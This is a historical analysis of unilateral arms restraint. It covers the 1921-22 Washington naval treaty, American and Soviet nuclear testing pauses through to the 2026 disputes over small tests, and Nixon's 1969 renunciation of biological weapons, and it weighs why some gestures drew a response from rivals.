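Britain had tried restraint before the conference, as Maurer recounts in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). At the end of the war the British government cancelled three sister ships of the battle cruiser *Hood*, hoping that the Americans would slow down too. Lord Grey, the ambassador in Washington in late 1919, was convinced that modest British naval budgets would set an example. But the Americans kept building, and in the winter of 1920–21 David Lloyd George's government reluctantly decided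 to compete. By the time of the conference it was spending money on four new capital ships.

### Why the strongest builder offered to stop

The United States had the world's largest economy and could afford a naval arms race better than any other country, but President Warren Harding could not count on Congress to pay for one. Voters wanted lower taxes after the war and a recession, and Congress voted overwhelmingly for Senator William Borah's resolution calling for naval talks with Britain and Japan.

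Thomas Buckley, another contributor to Goldstein and Maurer's book, sets out Harding's options. Finishing the ships and fortifying the Philippines and Guam would have cost a great deal and probably provoked more building. Even if all three countries had only completed their existing programmes, American, British and Japanese capital-ship tonnage would have been roughly 10:11:9 in 1928. Abandoning the American ships and asking for nothing in return would have pleased taxpayers but left Britain and Japan free to build. Harding could get a better balance by trading the ships for British and Japanese cuts than by building.

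Harding also stood to gain from a refusal. He wanted six battle cruisers built, and a month before the conference he told a friendly journalist that if the other powers would not agree, the United States would join the naval race in earnest. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, did not believe Britain or Japan would accept. If they had turned down a generous offer in public, Harding could have gone back to Congress for the money.

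An offer is poor evidence of peaceful intentions if its makers expect others to reject it. This mattered less in 1921 because Britain and Japan did not need to trust Harding. They could compare his terms with the cost of an arms race, and cheating would have been hard to hide because battleships take years to build and are difficult to conceal.

### The speech of 12 November

The delegates expected a speech of welcome. Hughes, who had kept his plan secret, instead named the ships that each navy should give up. Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, the Senate's print of the speeches and the proposal, listed these cuts:

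| | New ships to abandon | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 |
| All three | 26 (1,079,100 tons) | 44 (798,943 tons) | 1,878,043 |

The Associated Press report in The Tampa Times gave the same total tonnage but only 66 ships, apparently because it left out the four new British ones. Hughes also wanted Japan to drop eight more ships it had planned but not started. The United States had already spent over $330 million on the fifteen new ships it was offering to destroy.

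The conference then adjourned for two days. According to American Heritage's *1921 seventy five years ago*, world public opinion was overwhelmingly on Hughes's side by the time the delegates met again. Britain and Japan could still bargain over details, but refusing outright would have been embarrassing.

### What the treaty said

The five powers signed on 6 February 1922. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) set these ceilings, which put the three largest navies at a ratio of 5:5:3:

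| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, the treaty barred its signatories from starting new capital ships for ten years from the date of Hughes's speech. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The signatories had to tell one another when they began and finished each replacement, but the treaty provided for no inspections.

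The ratio was the hardest part for Japan. Its naval staff had calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, American planners had reached much the same conclusion, so they insisted on 60 per cent. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief Japanese delegate, overrode his officers and accepted 60 per cent, but he wanted a concession in return.

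Japan obtained a freeze on bases in the western Pacific. The United States could build no new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines or Guam, nor could Britain in Hong Kong, and Japan accepted the same rule for Formosa and several other island groups. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, thought Congress would never pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines, so he gave up little that he expected to have. The freeze was valuable to Japan because, without nearby bases, neither the United States nor Britain could easily use its larger fleet against Japan.

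Japan also insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a powerful new battleship on Hughes's list of ships to be scrapped. In compensation, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two.

The naval treaty was part of a wider settlement. Britain and Japan gave up their alliance, which had worried the United States, and nine powers promised equal access to trade with China. Lodge made the link explicit by scheduling the Senate's vote on the treaty that ended the alliance before its vote on the naval one.

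### Did American strength make the difference?

Hughes's offer did very well on the second of the four yardsticks, the rival's response. Britain and Japan accepted most of it within three months, and the agreed terms followed his proposal so closely that there is little doubt the two countries were responding to it.

Maurer attributes this largely to American power. His argument supports the general claim that restraint works best from a position of greater strength, because a rival that expects to lose a race has more to gain from ending it and is less likely to see the leader's offer as a sign of weakness. Lloyd George feared a contest with "the greatest resources in the world", and worried that Washington might retaliate by demanding harsher repayment of British war debts. Kato said he was at his wits' end over the cost of the Japanese programme. The British and Japanese economies both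 shrank by more than 8 per cent in 1921.

Britain had the strongest navy in the world when it cancelled its ships, but its restraint drew no response, whereas the later American offer drew one. If strength explains the difference, the strength that mattered was the ability to build more ships, which Britain was losing and the United States had in abundance.

The two offers also differed in other ways, any of which might have mattered as much as the shipyards. Lloyd George still wanted Britain to have the largest navy, so American leaders who followed his example would have been accepting second place. Hughes offered Britain equality, named the ships to be scrapped, and made American cuts depend on British and Japanese ones. American strength was partly an illusion, because Congress might not have paid to finish the ships under construction, but Britain and Japan could not safely assume that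 it would refuse. In the assurance game, a credible threat to build made restraint more attractive to them without making the United States any more trustworthy. Maurer doubts that the United States has comparable leverage over China today.

The Americans also had the advantage of reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams, which were deciphered by Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a small code-breaking office funded by the State Department and the Army. The U.S. Army's history office says the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. Hughes learned from these messages the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, credits Yardley in a historical note with enabling the United States to out-negotiate Japan.

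Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, is more cautious. He points out that Britain and the United States both demanded 5:5:3 from strong positions, and that the *New York Times* had guessed where Japan would give way. For Japan, the gap between 60 and 70 per cent was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Both navies thought this could affect the outcome of a war. It was still a small part of what the treaty removed, and the telegrams cannot explain why Japan was willing to stop building at all.

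### Ships scrapped and money saved

The final cuts were somewhat smaller than the 1.88 million tons Hughes had proposed. His total also overstated the direct reduction, because many of the older ships were obsolete and Britain had already scrapped some of the ships on his list.

The new ships are a better measure. Hughes wanted to stop 26 of them. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States completed two as battleships, and the two countries each turned two into aircraft carriers. The other nineteen never entered service. Maurer notes that this reverses the usual pattern in arms control, in which states scrap old weapons and protect promising new ones. Stephen Walt suspects that great powers mostly give up what they no longer want, but this case fits his view only partly, because the admirals badly wanted the ships and it was the politicians who did not want to pay for them.

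The savings are harder to estimate because they depend on what each country would otherwise have built. Japan probably saved the most relative to its income. Its prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told parliament that the conference would let him cut military spending and leave a small surplus. Britain avoided most of a programme that might have reached twelve capital ships.

In *Calculated Risks*, Bruce Berkowitz argues that the treaty may have been irrelevant because domestic politics would have stopped the race anyway. Maurer replies that naval leaders in all three countries expected the United States to finish its 1916 programme, and that the most likely agreement was one that let everyone build. He seems right about Britain and Japan, whose plans depended on what the Americans did. Berkowitz has a stronger case on the United States, because in the years after the treaty Congress would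 not pay even for all the ships the treaty allowed. Ferris estimates that the actual ratio slipped almost to 5:4:3, with Britain ahead.

### What escaped the limits

Hughes had also proposed ceilings for smaller ships, including 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines each for the United States and Britain. France resented its low battleship allowance and blocked these ceilings. It accepted the allowance only if the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines was left unlimited. The British delegates privately wanted more cruisers and would probably have objected if the French had not.

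The conference looks weak on the third yardstick, spread to third states. France and Italy gave up little by accepting the battleship limits, because neither had a large building programme, and France refused limits on the ships it meant to build.

The treaty capped individual cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the navies responded by building large cruisers. Hedley Bull later argued, as a warning to nuclear negotiators, that limits on battleships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines. The final US carrier allowance was well above the 80,000 tons Hughes had proposed. He had left naval aircraft out of his proposal because commercial planes were too easy to convert to military use. Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and their main targets were battleships the treaty had regulated.

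In 1927 the three largest naval powers met in Geneva to negotiate limits on cruisers. Britain offered to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to every class of ship, but at a tonnage the American government was unwilling to match. The Americans wanted a level that Congress would fund, and Japan asked for 5:5:3.5 in lighter ships. British code-breakers were reading American and Japanese telegrams, but the conference still collapsed. This suggests that knowing a rival's position helps only when the positions are close enough for a deal.

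A second attempt, in London in 1930, succeeded because Herbert Hoover and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, were determined to settle the cruiser dispute. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. Britain agreed to scrap five more old battleships, the United States three and Japan one, and all three countries accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept these new limits.

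The London treaty gave Japan a better ratio than 5:5:3 in lighter ships, and Japan's position was stronger still in practice. Ferris found that Japan's heavy cruisers were about a third heavier than its navy admitted, because of either cheating or inexperienced design. Japan also stripped its surplus battleship, the *Hiei*, for use as a training ship, and later refitted it for the Second World War.

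### Why Japan left

Japanese naval officers disliked the ratio from the start, and Kato had silenced them without persuading them. Their opposition became public over the London treaty, which Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted despite the naval general staff's objections. In 1930 and 1931 the Japanese public also learned that American code-breakers had read the Japanese delegation's telegrams in 1921, and that British and American diplomats had pressed Tokyo to accept the London terms. Ferris thinks these revelations discredited both the treaties and the liberals who had signed them. If so, the code-breaking did serious damage a decade after it may have gained the United States a battleship and a half.

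Japanese resentment of the treaty was real, though Japan had benefited from it. Japan scrapped less than either rival, and the freeze on bases left it dominant in the western Pacific. It would have fallen much further behind if the Americans had gone on building. Officers who wanted a Japanese empire in East Asia would have objected to any limit that kept their fleet smaller than the American one, so a ratio of 70 per cent would probably have delayed Japan's break with the treaty at best.

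Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in December 1934 the government gave the required two years' notice to end the naval treaty. By then, as the historian David Kaiser writes in Time, officers had terrorised civilian politicians by assassination and wanted a navy that could defeat Britain or the United States. Takahashi, finance minister again, still opposed large increases in military spending. Rebel soldiers murdered him in his bed in February 1936. The navy then built the *Yamato* class, the most powerful battleships in the world, in great secrecy.

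The battleship limits lasted fifteen years from Hughes's speech and survived several changes of government in all three countries. Critics think that time was worth less than it seems. Goldstein and Maurer argue that the limits made Britain and the United States rearm too slowly in the 1930s, and the historian Corelli Barnett thinks Britain should have kept its alliance with Japan and built more ships.

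The criticism that naval treaties slowed rearmament applies more to the London treaty of 1930 than to the Washington treaty. In 1922 Japan's government wanted to cooperate, and an expensive arms race would have weakened the politicians who favoured restraint. In 1930 Britain agreed to extend the pause in battleship building, which left its shipyards short of work and deprived it of new ships just before it needed them. In the United States, Congress could have paid for more of the ships that the treaties allowed.

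## Pauses in nuclear testing since 1958

A government that pauses nuclear testing keeps its weapons and gives up only the chance to prove new warhead designs by exploding them, so a pause is easy to announce and easy for a rival to dismiss. American and Soviet leaders tried pausing four times between 1958 and 1991, and only the last attempt led to a lasting halt.

*Good news* (Lendon, 2026), a CNN report, cites the Arms Control Association's count of nuclear tests since 1945: 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union, 210 by France, 45 each by Britain and China, six by North Korea, three by India and two by Pakistan. All but ten took place before September 1996, when the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear tests.

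### The first pause, 1958–61

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how fear of radioactive fallout turned the public against the tests. In 1954 fallout from an American test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to one man's death. A US government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

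Dwight Eisenhower was interested in a halt to nuclear testing, partly for the sake of his country's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in 1954. But the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, wanted to continue, and he was reluctant to overrule them.

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally stopping its nuclear tests. Eisenhower came under heavy political pressure to do the same, but he first wanted to know whether a ban could be verified. Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect nine in ten underground explosions down to five kilotons, the equivalent of 5,000 tons of TNT. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain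 did the same. Talks on a permanent ban were to open on 31 October. All three countries used September and October to carry out some last tests.

The Soviet announcement had drawn a response in only five months, but turning the pause into a treaty proved much harder. American negotiators insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, both to tell small tests from earthquakes and because Eisenhower hoped to open up Soviet society. Soviet negotiators wanted a veto over inspections. New American data then suggested, wrongly, that the Geneva scientists had badly underestimated how hard it was to detect tests. Even so, the two sides were close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the summit that might have settled it collapsed.

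Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. Both he and Kennedy were under pressure from their militaries. Technically, he broke no agreement with Washington, because Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the pause, although it had not tested since. American officials nevertheless remembered the episode as a betrayal. Kennedy ordered underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric ones the following spring.

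The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, almost as many as they and Britain had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years before the pause. Nearly three years of restraint had therefore postponed a good deal of testing but prevented little.

### Kennedy's halt in June 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both had new reasons to try again for a test ban. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he worried most about China. Shortly before Christmas 1962, Khrushchev wrote to him that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all", according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). Khrushchev now hinted that he would accept two or three inspections a year. The United States wanted eight to ten, though Kennedy was willing to consider five.

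On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He said that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", in the words that the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records. Several steps followed in quick succession:

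| Date in 1963 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June and just after | Kennedy halts atmospheric tests | Radio jammers go off so that citizens can hear the speech; *Pravda* and *Izvestia* print it in full |
| 15 June | | Khrushchev orders an end to production of strategic bombers |
| By 20 June | Agrees to a "hotline" between the two governments | Agrees to the hotline |
| 2 July | | Khrushchev publicly offers a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water |
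| 15 July | Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, says Washington would accept such a ban without inspections | Khrushchev withdraws his earlier offer of two or three inspections |
| 5 August | Signs the Limited Test Ban Treaty with Britain and the Soviet Union | Signs the treaty |

The Soviet Union also refrained from atmospheric tests, without formally announcing a halt. In *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, Matthew Bunn (2023) lists further steps that followed the treaty: parallel cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons, lower military budgets, and modest withdrawals of troops from the front line in central Europe. Khrushchev called this a policy of "reciprocal example".

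### Was it an experiment in GRIT?

In "The Kennedy Experiment," the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the months after Kennedy's speech as a real-world trial of conciliatory gestures. Much of what happened fits Osgood's GRIT plan. Kennedy first announced a new policy, then took a small step that left American security intact and let Khrushchev choose how to reply.

The best evidence for Etzioni's argument is Khrushchev's change of mind. American negotiators had proposed a ban that left out underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had dismissed the idea until the late spring of 1963. About four days after Kennedy's speech, he raised the idea himself with the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak. He later told Harriman that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt.

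But an internal American account written that August, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, weakens the case considerably. It records that Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed in private to hold the talks. In a joint letter in April, Kennedy and Macmillan had offered to send senior envoys, as the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow shows. At the time, the *New York Times*, quoted in the N.Z. Press Association's *TEST-BAN TALKS IN MOSCOW AGREED*, called Khrushchev's consent to the talks the "big new fact" of the announcement.

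The halt was also less of a sacrifice than it looked. American officials expected the Soviet Union to begin another series of atmospheric tests soon, while the United States would not be ready for one until the summer of 1964. The memorandum gives this as part of the reason for announcing the halt. Kennedy gave up about a year of tests that he could not have carried out, and Khrushchev would have taken the blame if he had gone ahead with his own. A hostile government could easily have made the same gesture, so it was a weak signal of peaceful intentions, at least to anyone who knew the American schedule.

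The decisions still drew some political criticism at home. Senator Barry Goldwater called them a "dreadful mistake", and Craig Hosmer, a Republican spokesman on testing, said that soft positions had never achieved anything with Communists.

Khrushchev had his own reasons for wanting a treaty. He disliked inspections, and a ban that exempted underground tests needed none. He was also quarrelling with China, which intended to test. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks recounts Harriman's theory, reported in July, that Khrushchev meant to gather as many signatures as he could and isolate China. Chinese and Soviet leaders were arguing face to face in Moscow during the treaty talks. There may also have been an American inducement. The August memorandum says that two senior American officials had apparently told the Soviet ambassador that a ban on atmospheric tests would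 help his country catch up in tactical nuclear weapons.

It is uncertain whether Kennedy had GRIT in mind. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), an earlier article by Matthew Bunn, says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine in Portland, Oregon, reported that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Sarah Bidgood, who also credits Kennedy with using the method, found the book listed in his papers. A correspondent in Michigan had sent one of the listed copies, so the listing does not prove that Kennedy read it.

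Kennedy never had to follow Osgood's hardest rule, which was to keep making gestures without a response, because Khrushchev responded at once. Etzioni himself thought that Washington tired of the exchange first. By the autumn Khrushchev was offering initiatives of his own, West Germany was complaining, and an election year was close. The events of 1963 show that a speech and a gesture that gives up little can speed up a bargain that both leaders already want. The episode resembles the conditional offers of the 1960s that secret talks had prepared, and it is poor evidence that restraint can win over an unwilling rival.

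The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, which greatly benefited public health. France and China did not join and kept testing above ground for years. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because it made underground testing routine.

### Gorbachev stops alone, 1985–87

Gorbachev's pause, which began on 6 August 1985, came much closer to Osgood's hardest rule. The United States did not join it, but he renewed it several times. It lasted about 19 months, until an American test in February 1987. In that time the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

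Ronald Reagan's government had several reasons to refuse, which Bidgood and Revill reconstruct from diaries, memoirs and declassified papers. One was the memory of 1961. Jack Matlock, who worked on Soviet policy in the White House, recalled officials who were determined "never to be taken in again" by a pause without verification.

Timing was another reason the United States did not join the Soviet testing pause in 1985. Reagan had begun a large programme of nuclear modernisation in 1981, including a new bomber and the MX missile, and his weapons designers wanted tests. The Soviet Union's own modernisation had slowed by 1985. Some American officials also believed that Moscow had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before the pause began. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and were asking the United States to stop before it could catch up.

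Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence, which Reagan refused to trade away. They may have been partly right, since a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit explained how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy and space weapons. In December 1985 Reagan decided that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence.

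The way Gorbachev announced the pause did not help its reception in Washington. He wrote to Reagan on 28 July and went on television the next day, which Matlock took as "typical Soviet procedure" when Moscow expected no agreement. Washington acted in much the same way, hurriedly inviting Soviet experts to watch a test in Nevada so that officials could present the invitation as a counter to the Soviet "ploy". The White House made the invitation public just before Gorbachev spoke. The Soviet news agency dismissed it as a distraction, and so both governments mistook a real offer for propaganda.

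A private approach from Gorbachev probably would not have persuaded the United States to stop testing. It might have made Reagan's officials less suspicious, but it would not have given them a reason to give up tests of weapons they were determined to build. Reagan preferred to keep testing even if Gorbachev's restraint was sincere.

The pause still had some effects. American and Soviet experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing, and formal negotiations followed. In January 1988 each side visited the other's test site, and later that year they carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's site. This work helped both countries to ratify, in 1990, two treaties from the 1970s that capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons.

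Bidgood and Revill credit the pause with helping to revive the subject. It wasn't the only cause, because Reagan had proposed in September 1984, before Gorbachev came to power, that the two countries exchange visits to test sites. The plan the two governments eventually carried out was closer to the American proposal than to the Soviet one, and it made testing easier to measure without reducing it.

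Gorbachev's persistence probably mattered more for his reputation. Alan Collins, a scholar of GRIT whom Bidgood and Revill quote, thinks that keeping the ban despite American resistance began to break down Western distrust of Soviet motives. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman found that it improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, allied governments and a few Reagan administration officials. Osgood predicted this for a state that continues its restraint when the other side does not reciprocate. However, Gorbachev was making so many other concessions by 1987 that nobody can isolate the effect of this one.

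### How the nuclear powers came to stop

On 5 October 1991 Gorbachev declared another pause, for one year, as part of his reply to George H. W. Bush's nuclear cuts. He gave up little by pausing, because the Soviet Union had not tested since 1990, and in August 1991 Kazakhstan had closed the Semipalatinsk site, where Soviet scientists had carried out 456 tests.

This time Congress responded. Within weeks, members of both houses introduced a bill to match the Soviet pause. Bush opposed a halt, but in October 1992 he signed a spending bill to which Congress had attached one. The law stopped American tests for nine months, allowed a small number until September 1996, mainly to check safety and reliability, and banned them after that unless another country tested. Bill Clinton extended the pause in 1993 and never used the permitted tests. The last American test explosion was in Nevada on 23 September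 1992.

Gorbachev had given up more in 1985 but achieved less. This time the Cold War was over, so few people in Washington still saw a Soviet pause as a trick, and there was no Soviet build-up to justify new warheads. Russia's new government kept the pause going, and France suspended its own tests in April 1992, which gave supporters of the American bill another argument. The Soviet step gave a majority in Congress something to match, though saying it created that majority would overstate its effect.

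The other nuclear powers stopped for different reasons. Britain tested its weapons in Nevada, so the American law left it without a test site. In France, President Jacques Chirac ended his predecessor's pause in 1995 and ordered six more explosions in the South Pacific, amid worldwide protests, before stopping for good in January 1996. China tested throughout the other countries' pauses and exploded its last declared device on 29 July 1996. Both governments wanted to finish their programmes before a treaty banned testing, much as the three powers had done in the autumn of 1958, and they joined the halt only once they had the data they wanted.

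Negotiations on a treaty had begun in Geneva in January 1994. India blocked the final text there, objecting among other things that it set no deadline for nuclear disarmament. Australia and other supporters then took the text to the General Assembly. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, however small.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. By August 2026 it had 179 parties but lacked ratifications from nine of the 44, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, has signed without ratifying, as have China, Egypt, Iran and Israel. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but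 withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

### Tests since the treaty

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests later that month. North Korea conducted six tests between 2006 and September 2017. None of the three had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so they broke with a widely shared practice but not with a commitment of their own. India and Pakistan have not tested since.

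Countries have conducted ten nuclear tests in thirty years, down from an average of about 40 a year between 1945 and 1996. By this measure, the halt is among the most durable results that unilateral pauses have helped to produce. It did not stop the countries that most wanted to prove that a first weapon worked. It has also been easier for some countries than for others, since the United States had results from 1,030 tests when it stopped and China had results from 45.

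India's tests in 1998 also ended the legal ban on American testing, because the 1992 law that imposed the ban lifted it if another country tested. Since then, the American pause has depended on the policy of whoever is president.

### The dispute over very small tests

In October 2025, Donald Trump said he had ordered preparations for American nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. On 5 November, Vladimir Putin told the Russian military to start preparing as well. For a few months it was unclear what Trump meant.

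Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said in February 2026 that the United States had no plan to return to huge explosions in the open air. He said it would match the small secret tests that it accuses China and Russia of conducting, at a time that Trump would choose (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*).

The main charge is that China conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Yeaw said that instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that day, and that China had probably muffled an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. American officials estimated the explosion's yield at ten tons of TNT. China called the allegations "outright lies". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and saw nothing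 unusual in satellite images of China's test site.

Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors the treaty, said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. He added that its network can detect only explosions of about 500 tons or more. The alleged test would have been a fiftieth of that size, so the lack of a detection does not show whether it took place.

Yeaw concludes that the treaty is a "fig leaf". He has a point about detection, which has troubled negotiators since 1958. The remedy he implies, American tests in reply, is less convincing. The treaty would let inspectors visit the site of a suspicious event, but only once it is in force, and the United States is one of the countries preventing that. American tests would also give China and Russia an excuse for larger ones. China's designers have had so few tests to learn from that they would probably gain more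 knowledge from a general return to testing than American designers would.

*Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Moscow business daily Kommersant for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reports that Russian officials blame the United States for keeping the treaty out of force. They say that the United States does not want to bind itself, and that its approach has now put the voluntary pause in doubt too.

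The most useful proposals resemble the 1988 exchange. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France suggested talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council on better ways to detect very small explosions. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes what has happened since. American officials disclosed in September that they had been talking quietly to China about the 2020 event. CNN reported in October that Washington had discussed mutual visits to test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied making that offer. Two days after the CNN report, Yeaw gave a presentation at the United Nations that several diplomats found confrontational. When it announced the presentation, the American mission said the world had been "hoodwinked" into believing in a norm against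 testing.

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps to limit weapons. As of early December 2026, Trump's order still stands, and the last nuclear test that any government has acknowledged is North Korea's, more than nine years ago.

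## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its own programme.

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, or toxins, which are poisons made by living things or synthetic copies of those poisons. An attacker can use them against people, livestock or crops.

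### A weapon that worked but had little use

By 1969 the American programme was about 25 years old and, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, had "finally reached fruition". The army had tested its weapons extensively on land and at sea, and calculated that it could mount a large-scale attack, although it kept only limited stocks of agents and delivery systems.

In April 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that he was increasingly concerned about the American chemical and biological weapons programmes and how they looked to the public. Kissinger ordered a review by several agencies the following month. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) called it the first thorough review of the subject at presidential level. He recalled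 that officials had treated the subject as taboo when he was Eisenhower's vice-president.

The President's Science Advisory Committee gave the review's most damaging assessment of biological weapons. It found that they acted more slowly than chemical weapons, spoiled sooner in storage and were less predictable in the field. The committee saw little use for them in battle and limited use in deterring or answering an attack, which the large American nuclear arsenal could already do more reliably. Planners struggled to write a doctrine for germ warfare because its effect depended on how well the enemy had prepared, and many officers disliked the weapons. The agencies argued at length, but on 18 November the National Security Council concluded that the "military retaliatory value" of biological weapons was "not great".

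Nixon therefore gave up weapons he did not much want, as Stephen Walt would expect of a great power, even though they had only just begun to work.

### Why he made it public

Political pressure made a public announcement more useful to Nixon than letting the programme shrink quietly, and most of that pressure concerned chemicals. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Soviet diplomats called this "a crime against humanity". Non-aligned governments were promoting a United Nations resolution that interpreted the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, as covering both tear gas and herbicides. At home, the public learned that the military had tested the nerve agent VX in the open air and dumped chemical weapons at sea. A petition demanding a full review of policy and an end to the use of herbicides in Vietnam attracted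 5,000 signatures. In October American diplomats feared "considerable difficulties" at the General Assembly if Washington still had no settled position.

By renouncing germs, Nixon could offer his critics something dramatic while keeping most of what they were complaining about.

Nixon also renounced biological weapons because he feared that other countries would imitate the United States. In 1964 the CIA had reported that any reasonably modern state, and many less developed ones, could acquire at least some chemical or biological capability with little difficulty. A country with thousands of nuclear weapons gains very little from a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, and it loses a good deal if others adopt it.

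Britain had already proposed a treaty that the United States could support. Having given up its own biological weapons, Britain suggested in July 1968 that they be covered by a separate treaty, arguing that they would be easier to deal with than chemical ones. Until then diplomats had always negotiated on the two together. According to Bidgood and Revill, the British may also have wanted to spare the Americans another debate about tear gas. Before Nixon's announcement, only Canada had supported the British draft.

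### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons, including in retaliation. He confined research to defensive work such as immunisation, asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the stocks, and endorsed the principles of the British draft treaty. The written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) includes two qualifications that he left out of his spoken remarks. The United States would seek "necessary safeguards" in the treaty, and its intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes so that an enemy who ignored the limits could not surprise the country.

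Nixon promised much less on chemical weapons. He repeated an existing pledge not to use lethal ones first and extended it to incapacitating chemicals. He also asked the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol, 44 years after its adoption. But the United States kept its chemical arsenal as a deterrent. The pledge did not cover tear gas or herbicides, and the United States went on using both in Vietnam.

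Toxins fell between biological and chemical weapons. Living things make them, but they cannot reproduce or infect anyone, so the military could have classed them as chemicals and kept them. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which put the November decisions into effect, required officials to review the remaining biological research every year, along with the policy on what to tell the public about it.

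### Destroying the stocks in the open

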